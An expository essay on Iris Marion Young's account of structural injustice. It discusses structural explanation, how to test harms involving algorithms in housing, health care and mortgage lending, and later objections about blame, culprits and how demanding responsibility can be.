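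Following Joel Feinberg and Robert Goodin, Young distinguished this kind of responsibility from a duty. A duty prescribes an action and ends once the action is performed, while a responsibility prescribes a result and leaves people to decide how to pursue it. Their jobs may not help them much in deciding. A retailer's spokeswoman issues statements of concern, its lawyer checks the contracts, and the sales clerk flatters the customer. All three do their jobs well and help keep the system going, but nobody has the job of protecting a worker who tries to start a union. Young wrote that changing this is "everyone's task and no one's in particular".

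### Power, privilege, interest and collective ability

If everyone who contributes to an injustice is responsible for it, most people are responsible for far more injustices than they could work on. Young first replied that this inevitably causes anxiety, but that anxiety is no reason to limit the claims of justice to what people find comfortable. She agreed, though, that people need some way to set priorities, and in 2004 she suggested looking at connection, power and privilege. Connection meant how easily one can trace a link to the people harmed. Its drawback was that people could overlook severe injustices because they hadn't noticed the link. The 2006 essay and the book use four considerations instead.

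*Power* is the ability to influence the process, and people with limited time should concentrate on injustices where they have more of it. *Privilege* means benefiting from the structure, and it matters because those who benefit can usually adapt to a change without serious hardship. *Interest* is what someone stands to gain or lose if the structure changes. *Collective ability* is access to a union, church, student group or other organisation that could take up the cause.

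An individual consumer has almost no power over a factory. She has privilege, since she enjoys cheap clothes and a wide choice, though a low-income shopper has less of it and would find higher prices harder to bear. Her interest is mixed, because she may dislike sweatshops but likes low prices. Her collective ability varies most. A student belongs to a university that can threaten to stop licensing its name to sportswear companies. City residents can ask their council to change how it buys uniforms, and in 2003 Milwaukee's council voted unanimously to buy staff clothing only from manufacturers that met certain labour standards.

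A major brand has great power because it places the orders and can set conditions for them. It is also privileged, since the largest profits usually go to companies near the top of the chain, and it can act through lawyers, managers and trade associations. But it mostly has an interest in keeping the structure as it is. Young thought this was common, because those with the most power to change a structure often benefit most from it. People with less power can meet their own responsibility by putting pressure on those who have more.

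The factory owner deserves blame for any laws he breaks and any workers he abuses. He has considerable power inside the factory but very little over the price he gets. He is better off than his workers but may be close to bankruptcy. If he raises wages alone, he may lose his orders, but if the state enforces the same minimum everywhere, he can treat his workers decently without being undercut. His interests are therefore less opposed to reform than they seem, and he could join other owners in asking for an enforced minimum.

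A worker has hardly any power by herself and no privilege in this system. She has the strongest interest in changing it, and her collective ability depends on whether she and her colleagues can organise without losing their jobs.

Young did not say how to weigh these considerations against each other. Interest is particularly hard to weigh. If a greater interest in change meant greater responsibility, as greater power does, a brand that profits from low wages would owe less than one that doesn't, and Young can't have meant that. Interest makes more sense as a reason for giving the people who suffer from a structure a leading part in changing it.

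### The responsibility of victims

Young's most contested claim is that workers share responsibility for changing the process because they take part in it too. Under the liability model, this would suggest that they had brought their troubles on themselves, but responsibility in Young's sense involves no blame. In her account, workers also help keep the system going, since people who badly need their jobs tend to comply and to urge their co-workers to comply.

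Young had practical reasons for the claim. Workers know what goes on in the factory when the inspectors have left, and they know one another. She cites research finding that employer-run monitoring schemes often fail, or even harm workers, when workers have no real part in them. Schemes that do no harm can still be paternalistic. But Young accepted that workers who can't safely organise need outsiders to publicise their complaints, give them money and put pressure on whoever is blocking the union.

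These reasons clearly support a right for workers to take part in reform, but it is less certain that they support a responsibility to do so, and critics have questioned this. Most people would say that a seamstress who keeps quiet because the last organiser was beaten has not neglected a responsibility. Young says that workers should resist "if they can", which allows for this case but does not specify how much danger a worker must face before she counts as unable to resist.

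## Structural explanation, from 1981

Young thought the housing market explains Sandy's homelessness better than Sandy's choices or her landlord's do. But a housing market consists of people making choices, so it isn't obvious what the market could explain that the choices don't. Philosophers of social science had been working on this problem for two decades before Young told Sandy's story, and their simplest example is about exam grades.

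### Who got the A, and why there was only one

In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), the philosopher Alan Garfinkel imagined telling a class of fifty students in advance that he would give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary wrote an original and thoughtful final exam and got the A. Garfinkel's explanation was that her exam was the *best*. He thought it was inadequate to say, as seems natural, that she got the A because her exam was original and thoughtful. Several students could have written exams like that, and all but one of them would still have missed the A.

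Someone might also ask why only one student got an A. The reason is the instructor's rule, which allowed only one. Facts about Mary or her classmates don't explain it, because there would still have been only one A if they had all worked twice as hard.

Garfinkel held that an explanation answers a question, and that the question assumes a set of alternatives. If each of the fifty students could get any of three grades, the class would have 3<sup>50</sup> possible results, or about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The rule allows only about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> of these, and in every one exactly one student gets an A. Anyone who explains the grades student by student is comparing the actual result with results the rule made impossible.

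The difference matters for advice. Bob may get the A next time if he studies harder, but then Mary won't. Sandy might have got the apartment if she had saved for the deposit instead of buying a car, but as long as there were fewer cheap apartments than families who needed them, some other family would have gone without.

### Lisa, Larry and the wage gap

Haslanger's *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2015) applied Garfinkel's argument to the question of why women remain economically worse off than men. Her example, taken from Susan Moller Okin and Ann Cudd, is a couple named Larry and Lisa, who are equally talented, educated and experienced. Neither has any prejudice about who should do what at home. They have a baby and can't afford decent childcare. Where they live, women earn on average 75 percent of what men earn.

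It makes sense for Lisa to be the one who cuts back or quits, unless the couple have reason to think their earnings will be unusual. If Larry can expect to earn $40,000 a year and Lisa $30,000, for example, the family loses $10,000 less when she stays at home than when he does. Larry then gains experience, which gives him more power in the relationship. Employers see that women often leave, so they hesitate to put women in demanding, well-paid jobs. This helps preserve the wage gap, so other couples later face the same choice.

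Haslanger explains Lisa's decision to quit by her social position as a wife and mother in a place with a wage gap and no affordable childcare. Lisa did quit because she wanted what was best for her family, but Larry presumably wanted the same thing, so that doesn't explain why she quit and he didn't. Haslanger's explanation is also more stable than one based on Lisa's thoughts, because it covers other women in her position who grew up differently and want different things.

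Haslanger thinks that injustice is easy to miss without such explanations. If women simply preferred to stay at home, there would seem to be nothing to do but respect that preference. But a structural explanation doesn't by itself show that anything is unjust. Garfinkel's grading rule, for example, explains Bob's B, but Bob may have no complaint. To judge Lisa's situation unjust, Haslanger needs a further premise, which she takes from Okin: the partner who earns less finds it harder to leave and is therefore more vulnerable to exploitation and abuse.

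The philosopher Rachel Sterken has questioned how large the structure in such an explanation should be. According to Valerie Soon's review *Social Structural Explanation* (2021), Sterken thinks local facts, such as whether Lisa's employer offers decent parental leave, sometimes explain Lisa's decision better than general facts about wives and mothers. A local explanation also shows more directly what somebody could change.

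### Replacing the people

Methodological individualists hold that we can, in principle, explain every social fact by facts about individuals and their dealings with one another. Some, such as Jon Elster, want causal explanations to be as fine-grained as possible. As Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit put the individualists' worry in 1992, it is hard to see how a structure could affect people except through their minds, and in that case the explanation is psychological.

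Jackson and Pettit replied with an analogy. Someone heats a closed flask of water until it cracks. One could explain the crack by tracing the particular molecules that struck the glass at that spot, but if those had gone elsewhere, others would have cracked the flask a moment later. The boiling water and the closed flask more or less ensured a crack. Jackson and Pettit called an explanation that cites these conditions a *programme explanation*. It leaves out the molecular details because the result doesn't depend on them.

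The analogy suggests testing a structural explanation by replacing the individuals and checking whether the outcome stays the same. If Lisa believes that mothers belong at home, she will quit her job, but if she is a feminist who dislikes housework, she may still quit because the family needs the larger salary. Soon's review gives a real example from the political scientist Jessica Trounstine, who studied racial segregation in American cities. Many white residents support strict land-use rules that price out people of colour. Some are racially resentful and others mainly want good schools and stable property values, but their choices can be indistinguishable.

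Structures can also affect people by shaping what they believe. Jackson and Pettit called this the "subversive" model. Growing up in a segregated city, for instance, may teach people the prejudices that keep it segregated. Soon's review treats the two models as compatible, and many cases probably involve both, but the models suggest different remedies. Changing people's minds may help if prejudice sustains segregation, but if property values sustain it, residents can give up their prejudices and still vote for the same rules.

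An individualist can object that the test replaces too few people. If we replaced every employer, legislator and spouse with people who all wanted equal pay and public childcare, Lisa's problem would disappear. That is correct, and few defenders of structural explanation would deny it. They claim that a description of the structure can be more informative than a list of everyone's motives, not that structures exist over and above what people do. Their claim is plausible for Lisa, who would make the same decision under many changes in people's characters, though not all. It would be false of a tenant whose landlord rejects her out of spite, because a different landlord would have accepted her. The test doesn't address whether the *wrongness* of a structure consists of individual wrongs.

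Haslanger replies to the individualists that structures limit what people can do, not just what they think. For example, she can't make idli, a South Indian steamed cake, without an idli steamer, however much she wants to. Lauren Ross, a philosopher of science, has developed this into an account of social structure as a causal constraint. *Macrostructural explanation in the social sciences* (2024) draws on the history of quantitative sociology to argue against both the constraint view and Jackson and Pettit's view.

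### Two views of what a structure is

Even if the structure explains why Lisa quit, changing it requires some idea of what it is, and sociologists disagree about this. Anthony Giddens, in *The Constitution of Society* (1984), held that structures exist only in people's practices and in their memories of how to carry them out. His model was language. English speakers follow the rules of grammar and keep those rules going by speaking, though hardly anyone speaks for that purpose. Young drew on Giddens when she warned against picturing structure as a scaffold.

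The historian and sociologist William Sewell revised this view in 1992. He described structures as schemas and resources that sustain each other. Schemas are shared ways of understanding things, and resources are the things themselves, including people's skills. Haslanger, who adopts his account, gives the example of an ear of corn, which can be food, a commodity or a religious symbol. If farmers treat it as a commodity and it sells well, they invest in new varieties, and the corn in the fields changes to fit that schema. Sewell thought structures change partly because people carry schemas from one setting into another. For instance, a tenant who has belonged to a trade union may organise her neighbours to bargain with the landlord.

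Margaret Archer objected that Giddens had merged structure and action so completely that nobody could study how one affects the other. In *Realist Social Theory* (1995), she separated them in time. People inherit conditions from earlier generations and act within them, and their actions either preserve or change those conditions for whoever comes next. Her example is the Cuban literacy campaign. If every person who can read teaches one other person to read each year, a country where a quarter of the people can read will reach full literacy in two years. A country where a twentieth can read will need five, even if its teachers are just as willing, because it inherited more illiteracy.

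Someone who accepts Giddens's view will try to change what people do and expect the structure to change as they do it, but it is hard to get enough people to change together. On Archer's view, the structure would change only after a delay, even if everyone agreed to act differently. If every lender in a city stopped discriminating tomorrow, families whose grandparents couldn't get mortgages would still have less wealth, and a model trained on old loan records would still learn from past discrimination. Sewell's account is closer to Archer's than Giddens's is, since a highway or a bank balance is a resource that outlasts the practice that produced it. Archer's stages seem more useful for planning a reform, because they lead reformers to ask which conditions will remain after everyone starts behaving better.

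### A test for AI harms

An investigator can combine these ideas into a procedure for investigating a harm that involves an AI system. The investigator first decides exactly what needs explaining, then changes the people, the model and the surrounding institution in turn to see which change removes the harm.

The letting agency that ranks applicants with an AI system puts Sandy near the bottom of its list. Suppose that 130 families in her city are looking for cheap homes and only 100 are available. Asking why Sandy went without a home when the family above her on the list didn't is like asking why Mary got the A, while asking why thirty families went without is like asking why there was only one A.

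The investigator varies the people by imagining other clerks, engineers and landlords with the same jobs and ordinary motives. If a different clerk would have noticed an obvious error in Sandy's file, there is individual fault to look into. If any clerk would have followed the ranking, the clerk probably isn't at fault, though someone else might be. She varies the model by replacing it with a more accurate one, an experienced human or a lottery. Sandy may then get a home, and this is an important improvement if the old model systematically marked down single mothers. But thirty families still go without a home, and only a change in the surrounding institution, such as building more homes, reduces that number.

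In other cases, changing the model helps a great deal. Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, discuss an algorithm that American hospitals used to pick out patients with complex needs for extra care. Researchers reported in 2019 that it selected too few Black patients, given how ill they were. It predicted medical costs quite accurately for both Black and white patients. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so low costs made them look healthier than they were. A model that predicts illness more directly should remove much of the disparity in who gets extra care, though not the disparity in spending.

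Himmelreich and Lim offer several explanations for the lower spending. Many Black patients live further from medical facilities, many trust the medical system less, and doctors may respond less to their needs because of stereotypes. To test the last explanation, the investigator has to decide what beliefs and training the replacement people have. If new doctors share the old ones' stereotypes, the disparity persists and looks structural, but if they don't, it may shrink and look like individual bias. Himmelreich and Lim count widespread stereotypes as part of the structure even when they operate through individual doctors, which implies that the replacements should come from the same society and have had the same training.

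The two cases also illustrate a warning from the philosopher Alex Madva, which Soon's review describes. Madva thinks people who group many disparities into one pattern tend to look for a single cause and overlook the different mechanisms. Both algorithms disadvantage people who are already badly off, but a better model would help many of the patients and none of the thirty families.

### A simulated mortgage market

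In *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, Zhang and Hosoi (2024) compared changing an algorithm's decisions with changing what happens after them. They built a mathematical model of mortgage lending with an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. Each applicant has a probability π of repaying on time, and the lender approves everyone whose π is at least β, the same threshold for both groups. If an approved borrower pays on time, her π rises by *k*, because repayment builds credit and owning a home builds wealth. If she pays late, her π falls by *ck*, where *c* measures the severity of the penalty. A rejected applicant's π doesn't change. The lender then repeats the process.

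On average, an approved borrower's π changes by *k*[π − *c*(1 − π)], so it rises only if π is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). Suppose *k* is 0.1 and *c* is 2, so that a late payment lowers π by twice as much as a timely payment raises it. The break-even point is then two thirds. A borrower with a 90 percent chance of repaying gains 7 percentage points on average, and one with a 70 percent chance gains only 1. The gap between them widens even though the lender applied the same rule to both and knew their chances exactly, so more accurate prediction can't prevent it.

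Changing the threshold doesn't help the disadvantaged group catch up either. Zhang and Hosoi say in their introduction that, under certain conditions, any threshold either preserves the inequality or harms the better-off group without helping the worse-off one. One of their corollaries makes the stronger claim that the advantaged group gains at least as much as the other at every threshold. This appears too strong. Suppose *k* and *c* are as before, everyone in the advantaged group has a 40 percent chance of repaying, everyone in the other group has a 20 percent chance, and the threshold is 30 percent. Only the advantaged group gets loans, and its members lose 8 points on average because they so often pay late. This narrows the gap without making anyone better off.

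Lowering *c* slows the growth of the gap between borrowers. If the penalty is halved to 1, the borrower with a 70 percent chance of repaying gains 4 points instead of 1, while the borrower with a 90 percent chance gains 8 instead of 7. The gap still widens at first, but borrowers who started behind can eventually catch up because no one's chance of repaying can exceed 100 percent.

Zhang and Hosoi simulated three policies over twenty rounds, with samples of 1,000 applicants. One policy changed only the threshold. Another also reduced the penalty for everyone, and the third reduced it by twice as much but only for the disadvantaged group. They scored the results by how equal the groups ended up and how much the groups' prospects changed overall, and varied the weight on each. When equality counted most, changing the threshold often scored best, because making the advantaged group worse off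 is one way to make the groups equal. Targeting the disadvantaged group tended to do best when overall gains counted most, since people who are already near 100 percent have little left to gain. However, the scoring formula as printed takes the absolute value of each group's change, which would reward a loss as much as a gain, so the exact rankings deserve some caution.

The researchers also tried the model on real data, using Fannie Mae records of Massachusetts mortgages from early 2017 to estimate how the risk of late payment varied with the size of the loan, the borrower's debts and two other features. They then applied the estimates to people who had sought mortgages in the state in 2021. White applicants had the better distribution of predicted risk throughout. In the simulation, the choice of policy hardly mattered when *c* was below 1, because both groups ended up almost certain to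 repay anyway. When *c* was higher and a large reduction was possible, reducing the penalty for everyone did best.

Zhang and Hosoi used the data only to set the applicants' starting positions. They did not estimate *c* or *k* from it, so the exercise can't show how much a real reduction in penalties would achieve. They also note that real borrowers don't reapply every round, and that people who expect rejection never apply. Their suggestions include a smaller drop in credit score after one late payment and wider use of forbearance, which lets borrowers postpone payments in a crisis. They think the model may fit renters better than homeowners, because a single missed rent payment is much more likely to lead to an eviction filing.

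### When changing one thing changes others

The test works best when an investigator can change one thing and leave the rest alone. On James Woodward's influential account of causation, one factor causes another if intervening on the first would change the second without changing anything else in the system. Nobody could intervene on patriarchy or capitalism in this way, because each consists of many norms, practices and material conditions, and a change large enough to remove it would also alter most of the rest of the system. Soon's review describes getting around this problem by treating claims about structure as claims about the numerical settings of a causal model, such as the penalty *c*. We can calculate what would happen if late payments cost half as much, but the question of what would happen without an unjust housing system is too broad to answer this way.

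Even *c* may not be independent of lenders' other decisions. If a regulator limits the penalties for late payment, lenders may respond by raising interest rates or approving fewer people. In Zhang and Hosoi's simulations, policymakers can reduce the penalty without causing any such response.

Testing one change at a time can also mislead. Suppose Sandy ranks too low to get an apartment and also can't pay the deposit. Replacing the agency's model and dropping the deposit would together house her, but neither would alone, so an investigator who tries them separately will conclude that neither matters. If a harm instead requires two causes together, removing either one prevents it, so each looks like the whole explanation. Trying the changes in combination solves both problems in principle. But ten possible changes, each made or not made, give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for any city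 to try on its tenants.

Several different changes may also each be enough to remove the harm, and then people have to choose which one to call the cause. The philosopher Robin Zheng argues that we tend to pick out the factors we are willing to change and treat the rest as background. Robert Nozick once mocked this habit as "normative sociology", the study of what the causes of problems ought to be. Soon's review defends Zheng by arguing that the causal facts stay the same whichever of them we emphasise. A company that sells ranking software may regard the housing shortage as the cause of Sandy's trouble, while a tenants' group may blame the software. They could agree about what each change would achieve and still disagree about who ought to make it.

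## Objections about blame, demands and reduction, 2011 to 2026

Most of Young's critics accept that a housing market or a supply chain can leave people badly off without anyone intending it, but some argue that a structure can't wrong anybody unless some person has done wrong. Others think she lets people off too lightly by refusing to blame them, or that she asks more of them than anyone could do.

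One shopper's case can test all of these objections. Joan, a hospital nurse, buys a $20 shirt from a large clothing chain. The woman who sewed it works fourteen hours a day in peak season, for low pay, in a building with blocked exits. Joan has read about such factories, but she doesn't know which one made her shirt, and that factory would run the same way if she had bought nothing.

### Looking for culprits

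Estlund (2020), in *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, describes what he calls the culprit problem. If nobody acted wrongly, it is hard to see how the result could be wrong and not merely bad. Secular philosophers share this difficulty with the Catholic Church, whose debate Estlund recounts. In October 1971 the *New York Times* reported that a world synod of bishops was moving towards counting "structural" injustice as sin. Pope John Paul II later agreed that a social structure could be sinful, but held that the sin in it always comes from individuals.

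The difference matters to the seamstress because her resentment is fitting if she has suffered an injustice. If she is merely unfortunate, people may pity and help her, but her resentment is a mistake, like anger at a stone after stubbing a toe on it. Estlund calls resentment, indignation and similar feelings "grievance attitudes", and thinks that people who complain of structural injustice normally mean to justify these attitudes. Defenders of the idea can therefore find culprits, explain how someone can have a grievance without any culprit, or concede that the situation is bad but not wrong.

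Some critics argue that culprits are easier to find than Young thought. In the story of Sandy, Young considered the people Sandy deals with and cleared them of blame one by one. Estlund finds this exercise powerful but thinks Young stopped too soon, since she hardly considered lawmakers, lobbyists, voters, or people who could have voted and didn't. Barry and Ferracioli make the same complaint in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2013). They think Sandy's situation is largely the result of politicians' bad decisions about how much to spend on social housing and whether investors may leave homes empty.

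Blame also covers omissions, carelessness and what Estlund calls legacy wrongs, which cause harm after the wrongdoers have gone. A builder who ignored the building code has wronged the people crushed when his building collapses, even if he died years earlier. Similarly, many racial inequalities today result from racist acts by people who are now dead.

On this wider view, many people are to blame for the conditions in which Joan's shirt was made. The factory owner blocked the exits, inspectors may have neglected to visit, and the chain's managers may have set a price that they knew was too low to pay for a safe building. But Collins points out in *Rage Against the Machine*, a reply to Estlund, that the culprits may be too few, or not culpable enough, to account for how bad a situation is. The seamstress's low wages, for example, may owe as much to the lack of other jobs nearby as to anything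 her employer did. Estlund does not claim that hidden wrongs cover every case.

### The hurricane problem

Estlund has a separate argument, which doesn't assume that every wrong needs a culprit, against what he calls purely structural injustice, meaning injustice that consists only in how a society is structured. Nobody has a grievance against a hurricane, but a hurricane could in principle produce any social structure, if we describe the structure without mentioning its origin. The structure alone therefore can't justify a grievance. If every wrong justifies a grievance, the structure alone can't amount to a wrong either.

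He illustrates this with a town called Plainville, where the police used to catch enough muggers to deter the rest. A hurricane destroys the police force, and nobody can replace it for several years. The stronger residents can now rob the weaker ones with impunity, even if they choose not to. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's influential account, this power counts as domination, although only the hurricane brought it about.

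A pattern of behaviour can have natural causes too. Suppose some employers tend to hire men, an equal number tend to hire women, and the rest have no tendency either way. A pandemic then kills mostly employers who do not favour men. Employers as a whole now favour men, although none of the survivors has changed how they hire.

Young defined structural injustice as the result of *social* processes, which excludes hurricanes, but her definition doesn't explain why a social cause should matter. In the version of his article published in *Ethics* in 2024, Estlund asks what such a cause adds if it doesn't add a culprit.

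Even if Joan and everyone else wrong the seamstress by doing nothing to help, their neglect can't explain why the situation was unjust to begin with, because people can neglect a duty to put something right only after it has gone wrong. Estlund calls this the "unjust already" problem, and it rules out what may be the most natural defence of Young, which is that this neglect makes the situation unjust.

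### Anger at a structure

The 2024 version includes a case in which a patient will die today unless Dr Slice cuts him open and Dr Patch sews him up. Neither surgeon can do the other's job, and both are unwilling because they are racists and the patient is Black. Slice would achieve nothing by cutting if Patch won't sew, and Patch has the same excuse, so the patient dies although neither surgeon *acts* wrongly. Joan can make a similar excuse without having any bad attitude, if no other shopper would join her in a boycott.

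According to Collins, Estlund ends by suggesting that we blame every culprit we can find, including the dead and the negligent, and admit that the rest of the situation is bad. He thinks we should then give up any resentment that no culprit has earned. He concedes that this leaves structural injustice a "rough and disunified" idea. Collins objects that his suggestion also fails people who are angry at patriarchy or white supremacy as such.

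She instead treats a structure as an object made up of people in stable relations, as a machine is made up of parts. It lasts while the people in it come and go. She then separates the *target* of anger from its *audience*. Blame can serve to protest, or to bring other people's moral understanding closer to one's own. The seamstress can direct her anger at the garment industry so that Joan and the chain's managers take notice, without accusing Joan of anything. Joan and the managers can also answer on the industry's behalf, as a head of state apologises for a crime the state committed centuries ago. Blaming a hurricane can't work this way, because no people make it up or keep it going.

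Collins's account has an advantage in a case like Plainville because it makes the grievance depend on what keeps a structure going rather than on what started it. If, long after the storm, the town's residents still behave in ways that leave the weak unprotected, the weak may have a complaint that they didn't have on the first day. But Collins is more convincing about the purpose of anger at structures than about whether it is deserved. A state has an office whose holder can apologise on its behalf. The garment industry has no such office, and it would be odd for Joan to apologise in its place.

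In a talk called *Is Purely Structural Wrong an Illusion?* (2025), Estlund tried to explain why such cases seem wrong even without culprits. They closely resemble the results of wrongdoing, including that somebody benefits, so we react as if somebody had done wrong. He compares this to feeling in danger on a ledge you know is safe. This explanation would remove one reason to believe in purely structural wrongs, but it can't show that there are none. We call the fear on the ledge an illusion because we have separate evidence that the ledge will hold, but nobody has comparable evidence that structures are harmless.

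Other philosophers also believe in wrongs without wrongdoers. John Rawls held that fair background conditions tend to erode even when everyone deals fairly, and that the resulting injustice is a moral wrong. Estlund admits that he hasn't refuted Rawls. *Structural Injustice and the Tyranny of the Scales* (Sankaran 2021) argues from historical examples in which people had the same motives but different institutions led to morally different outcomes, a difference that someone who judged only the people would miss. This is a good reason to evaluate structures as well as people, though it doesn't explain whom the victims may resent.

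The reduction objection therefore holds only in a weaker form. Anyone who says that no one is to blame for a structural injustice should examine omissions and the past much more closely than Young did. But nobody has shown that a thorough search will always find enough culprits, and those who defend the idea of purely structural wrongs still need to explain what makes such cases wrong.

### Ten years of doing nothing

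In *Responsibility for Justice*, Young wrote that people who don't keep watch on their institutions fail in their responsibility, "even though we have committed no crime and should not be blamed". Martha Nussbaum disagreed in her foreword to the book. If Joan has a responsibility to do something about sweatshops now, and in ten years she still hasn't done anything, she has failed to do what she should have done, which is an ordinary reason to blame her. On Young's account, the task always seems to lie in the future, so no past failure is ever counted against anyone. Estlund is inclined to agree with Nussbaum, and regards such a failure as culpable negligence.

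Barry and Ferracioli develop the point in three ways. They find Young's view inconsistent over time, because it gives Joan weighty reasons to act today but no weightier ones later if she ignores them. They also find it unfair, because a country that wasted its money on weapons could ask more prudent countries to pay a larger share of the cost of improving its own workers' conditions, merely because they can now afford it. Finally, they argue that Joan has less incentive to act if she knows that nobody will hold her past inaction against her.

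Young allowed others to criticise people who do nothing, but she distinguished this from blaming them. Her best defence is that this kind of responsibility leaves people free to decide how to pursue the result, so it is hard to say exactly when Joan has failed. If Joan has spent ten years working on housing instead, she can reasonably say that she did her part elsewhere. But if she has done nothing about any injustice in that time, it is hard to see how criticising her differs from blaming her.

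Nussbaum's objection therefore still holds, but Young could have accepted it with little change to her theory. Joan would deserve blame for her inaction, not for the seamstress's wages. She would also deserve that blame only if she already had a forward-looking responsibility, which is what Young set out to explain.

### Stretching the liability model

Barry and Ferracioli also think that a better version of the liability model could serve most of the purposes for which Young wanted a new model. Young assumed that a person is liable for a harm only if it would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without that person. Barry and Macdonald, in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, imagine ten people pushing a rock down a hill, where it crushes a car. Any five of them could have moved the rock. If any one of the ten had not pushed,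 the car would still have been crushed, so Young's test leads to the absurd conclusion that none of them is liable.

Some lawyers use another test, under which a person contributes to a harm if she was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to bring it about. Any five of the ten people pushing make up such a set, and four would not be enough, so all ten contribute. If a factory stays open as long as shoppers buy 10,000 of its shirts a month, and they buy 12,000, Joan's purchase makes no difference. But it is a necessary part of many sets of 10,000 purchases, so under this test she helps keep the factory open.

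We also need to know whether Joan is liable to blame or only to bear some of the burden of putting things right, a distinction Barry and Ferracioli draw. Young was mostly interested in the burden. Barry and Ferracioli would assign it to anyone who helps to sustain unjust rules, can find out about reforms that would help, and could support those reforms without great sacrifice. Barry and Macdonald add that the harm need only have been foreseeable, and that people may have to make an effort to learn what they are connected to.

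This version fits the clothing chain well, since it can find out about its suppliers and could afford to pay them more. It fits Joan less well, because liability normally requires that someone fell short of a standard of care. It isn't clear what care would have required of her in the shop, when the other shirts on sale probably came from similar factories. Dropping the standard of care and asking all contributors to help pay for reform would come very close to Young's own view. Beck (2020), in *Two forms of responsibility*, agrees with Young that structural injustice needs a new conception of responsibility but rejects several of the assumptions behind her division into two models. The case of Joan suggests that the division is less sharp than Young made it.

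Young also had a practical objection to blame, which is that it makes people defensive. Barry and Ferracioli reply that blaming Nike helped the anti-sweatshop movement to mobilise ordinary shoppers. Smyth (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*, argues more generally that Young's model is unrealistic because it neglects the role of emotions in moral life. Both sides may be right about different people, since shoppers who enjoy blaming Nike might well stop listening if campaigners blamed them too.

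### When someone can trace the harm

Jude Browne suggests that untraceability defines structural injustice. If it does, the liability model covers harms that we can trace to particular agents, and Young's model covers the rest. On Browne's view, a case can also move from one model to the other. Suppose a new law makes the chain publish its suppliers, and a journalist discovers that the fourteen-hour days followed a rush order that the chain's managers knew the factory couldn't meet otherwise. The long hours are now a matter of fault, but the low wages throughout the district remain structural because no single order explains them.

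This answers the complaint that Young's examples are full of culprits, because she can stop calling a harm structural once investigators find who caused it. But it also makes the category depend on the state of the records. When the journalist publishes, the seamstress's injustice is no longer called structural, though nothing else changes for her. A company could even keep its harms "structural" by keeping poor records. It would be better to count only harms that nobody *could* trace, though we would often be unsure which harms those are.

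Guljar (2026) defends Young in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame* by arguing instead that liability can't be extended far enough. Guljar examines three theories that might seem to extend it. Christopher Kutz holds that people who join a common project share responsibility for the harm it does, but shoppers have no common project. David Miller holds that a careful driver who hits a pedestrian is responsible for the injury without being at fault, but in that case we know which car hit whom. Robert Goodin holds that people with power over the vulnerable must protect them, but Guljar thinks this turns a political problem into a series of private relationships.

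These criticisms have some force, but Barry and Macdonald's version escapes at least two of them because it requires neither a common project nor a harm that depended on one person. Barry and Macdonald also think Young dismissed Kutz too quickly, since Kutz explains at length how his theory could cover harms that nobody planned together.

Guljar's more original idea is "transformative sanctions", penalties that aim to disrupt an unjust structure instead of giving offenders what they deserve. He argues that punishing individuals leaves the structure alone, but letting everyone off implies that the victims' suffering doesn't matter. The courts are also part of the problem, because a worker who faces eviction as a result of the state's own labour and housing laws may steal to survive, and the same state will then punish her. Young's considerations of power, privilege, interest and collective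 ability would help to decide who should face transformative sanctions.

The clothing chain might then have to pay because it can change how it places orders, whether or not anyone can prove it guilty. That seems acceptable for a large company, which already pays taxes and follows regulations without having done wrong. Penalising Joan would be much harder to justify. Most people think a person must have done something to deserve punishment, and if Joan hasn't, a useful effect on the garment industry wouldn't justify punishing her. Maeve McKeown makes a similar distinction between the powerful and everyone else, though she holds that the powerful bear moral responsibility too.

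Goodin and Barry (2021), in *Responsibility for structural injustice*, reject Young's contrasts between looking backward and looking forward and between individual and collective responsibility. They keep her much less developed idea that people should take a stand against structural injustice even if it will probably achieve nothing. Joan could refuse to buy the shirt and tell the chain why. Her reason wouldn't depend on making a difference, so it wouldn't matter that nobody can trace the effect of one purchase. The weakness is that a stand may take Joan little effort and barely help the seamstress.

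### Too many structures

Joan is connected to far more than a dozen structures. Her phone connects her to miners, her rent to other tenants, and her pension to the workers of every company the fund invests in. If she gave one hour a month to each of a hundred structures, she would spend about 23 hours a week on them in addition to her job.

Young replied that people can set priorities according to their power, privilege, interest and collective ability. In *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, Gunnemyr describes the resulting responsibility as binding, all things considered, but discretionary. Joan may therefore focus on the hospital's uniforms and leave the miners to someone else. This makes her task manageable, but Young never said how much Joan must do in total.

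Barry and Macdonald distinguish between how *stringent* a responsibility is and how *demanding* it is, which helps a little here. People can't easily excuse themselves from a stringent responsibility, but it may still require very little of them. Perhaps Joan owes only two hours a week, but being tired doesn't excuse her from them. The distinction explains how her responsibility could be both serious and limited, but not where the limit is.

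Gunnemyr also argues that participating in an unjust structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for being responsible for changing it. Suppose Joan starts sewing all her own clothes from old curtains. She no longer takes part in the garment industry, so on Young's view her responsibility for it seems to end. Yet she is as able to help as before, and it would be strange if she could escape responsibility so easily. But if ability to help matters more than connection, Joan is responsible for more injustices, because she could probably help with many in which she has no part.

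Robin Zheng proposed a more definite limit in *What Is My Role in Changing the System?* (2018). On her "role-ideal model", people are responsible for structural injustice through their social roles, such as parent, colleague, employer or citizen. A role comes with expectations but leaves room for a person's own view of how to perform it well, which Zheng calls a role-ideal. Joan may decide that a good nurse cares where the hospital's uniforms come from, and ask the purchasing department. As a union member, she can propose that the union raise the issue with management. Zheng thinks structures change when people throughout a system push at the boundaries of their roles in this way.

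Since Joan has only a few roles, this is more manageable than a list of every structure she is involved in. It also gives her something practical she can do soon. The people she deals with in each role, such as her colleagues, can fairly criticise her if she does nothing.

But the structure also shapes the roles. Young's example of a clothing retailer's lawyer is awkward for Zheng, because he helps to keep the system going by doing his job well. She can answer that he has a poor ideal of what a lawyer should be, but his employer may have a different ideal and can dismiss him. A seamstress who pushes at the boundaries of her role may risk a beating. Some injustices may also fall outside everyone's roles, as Young feared when she observed that protecting a union organiser was nobody's job.

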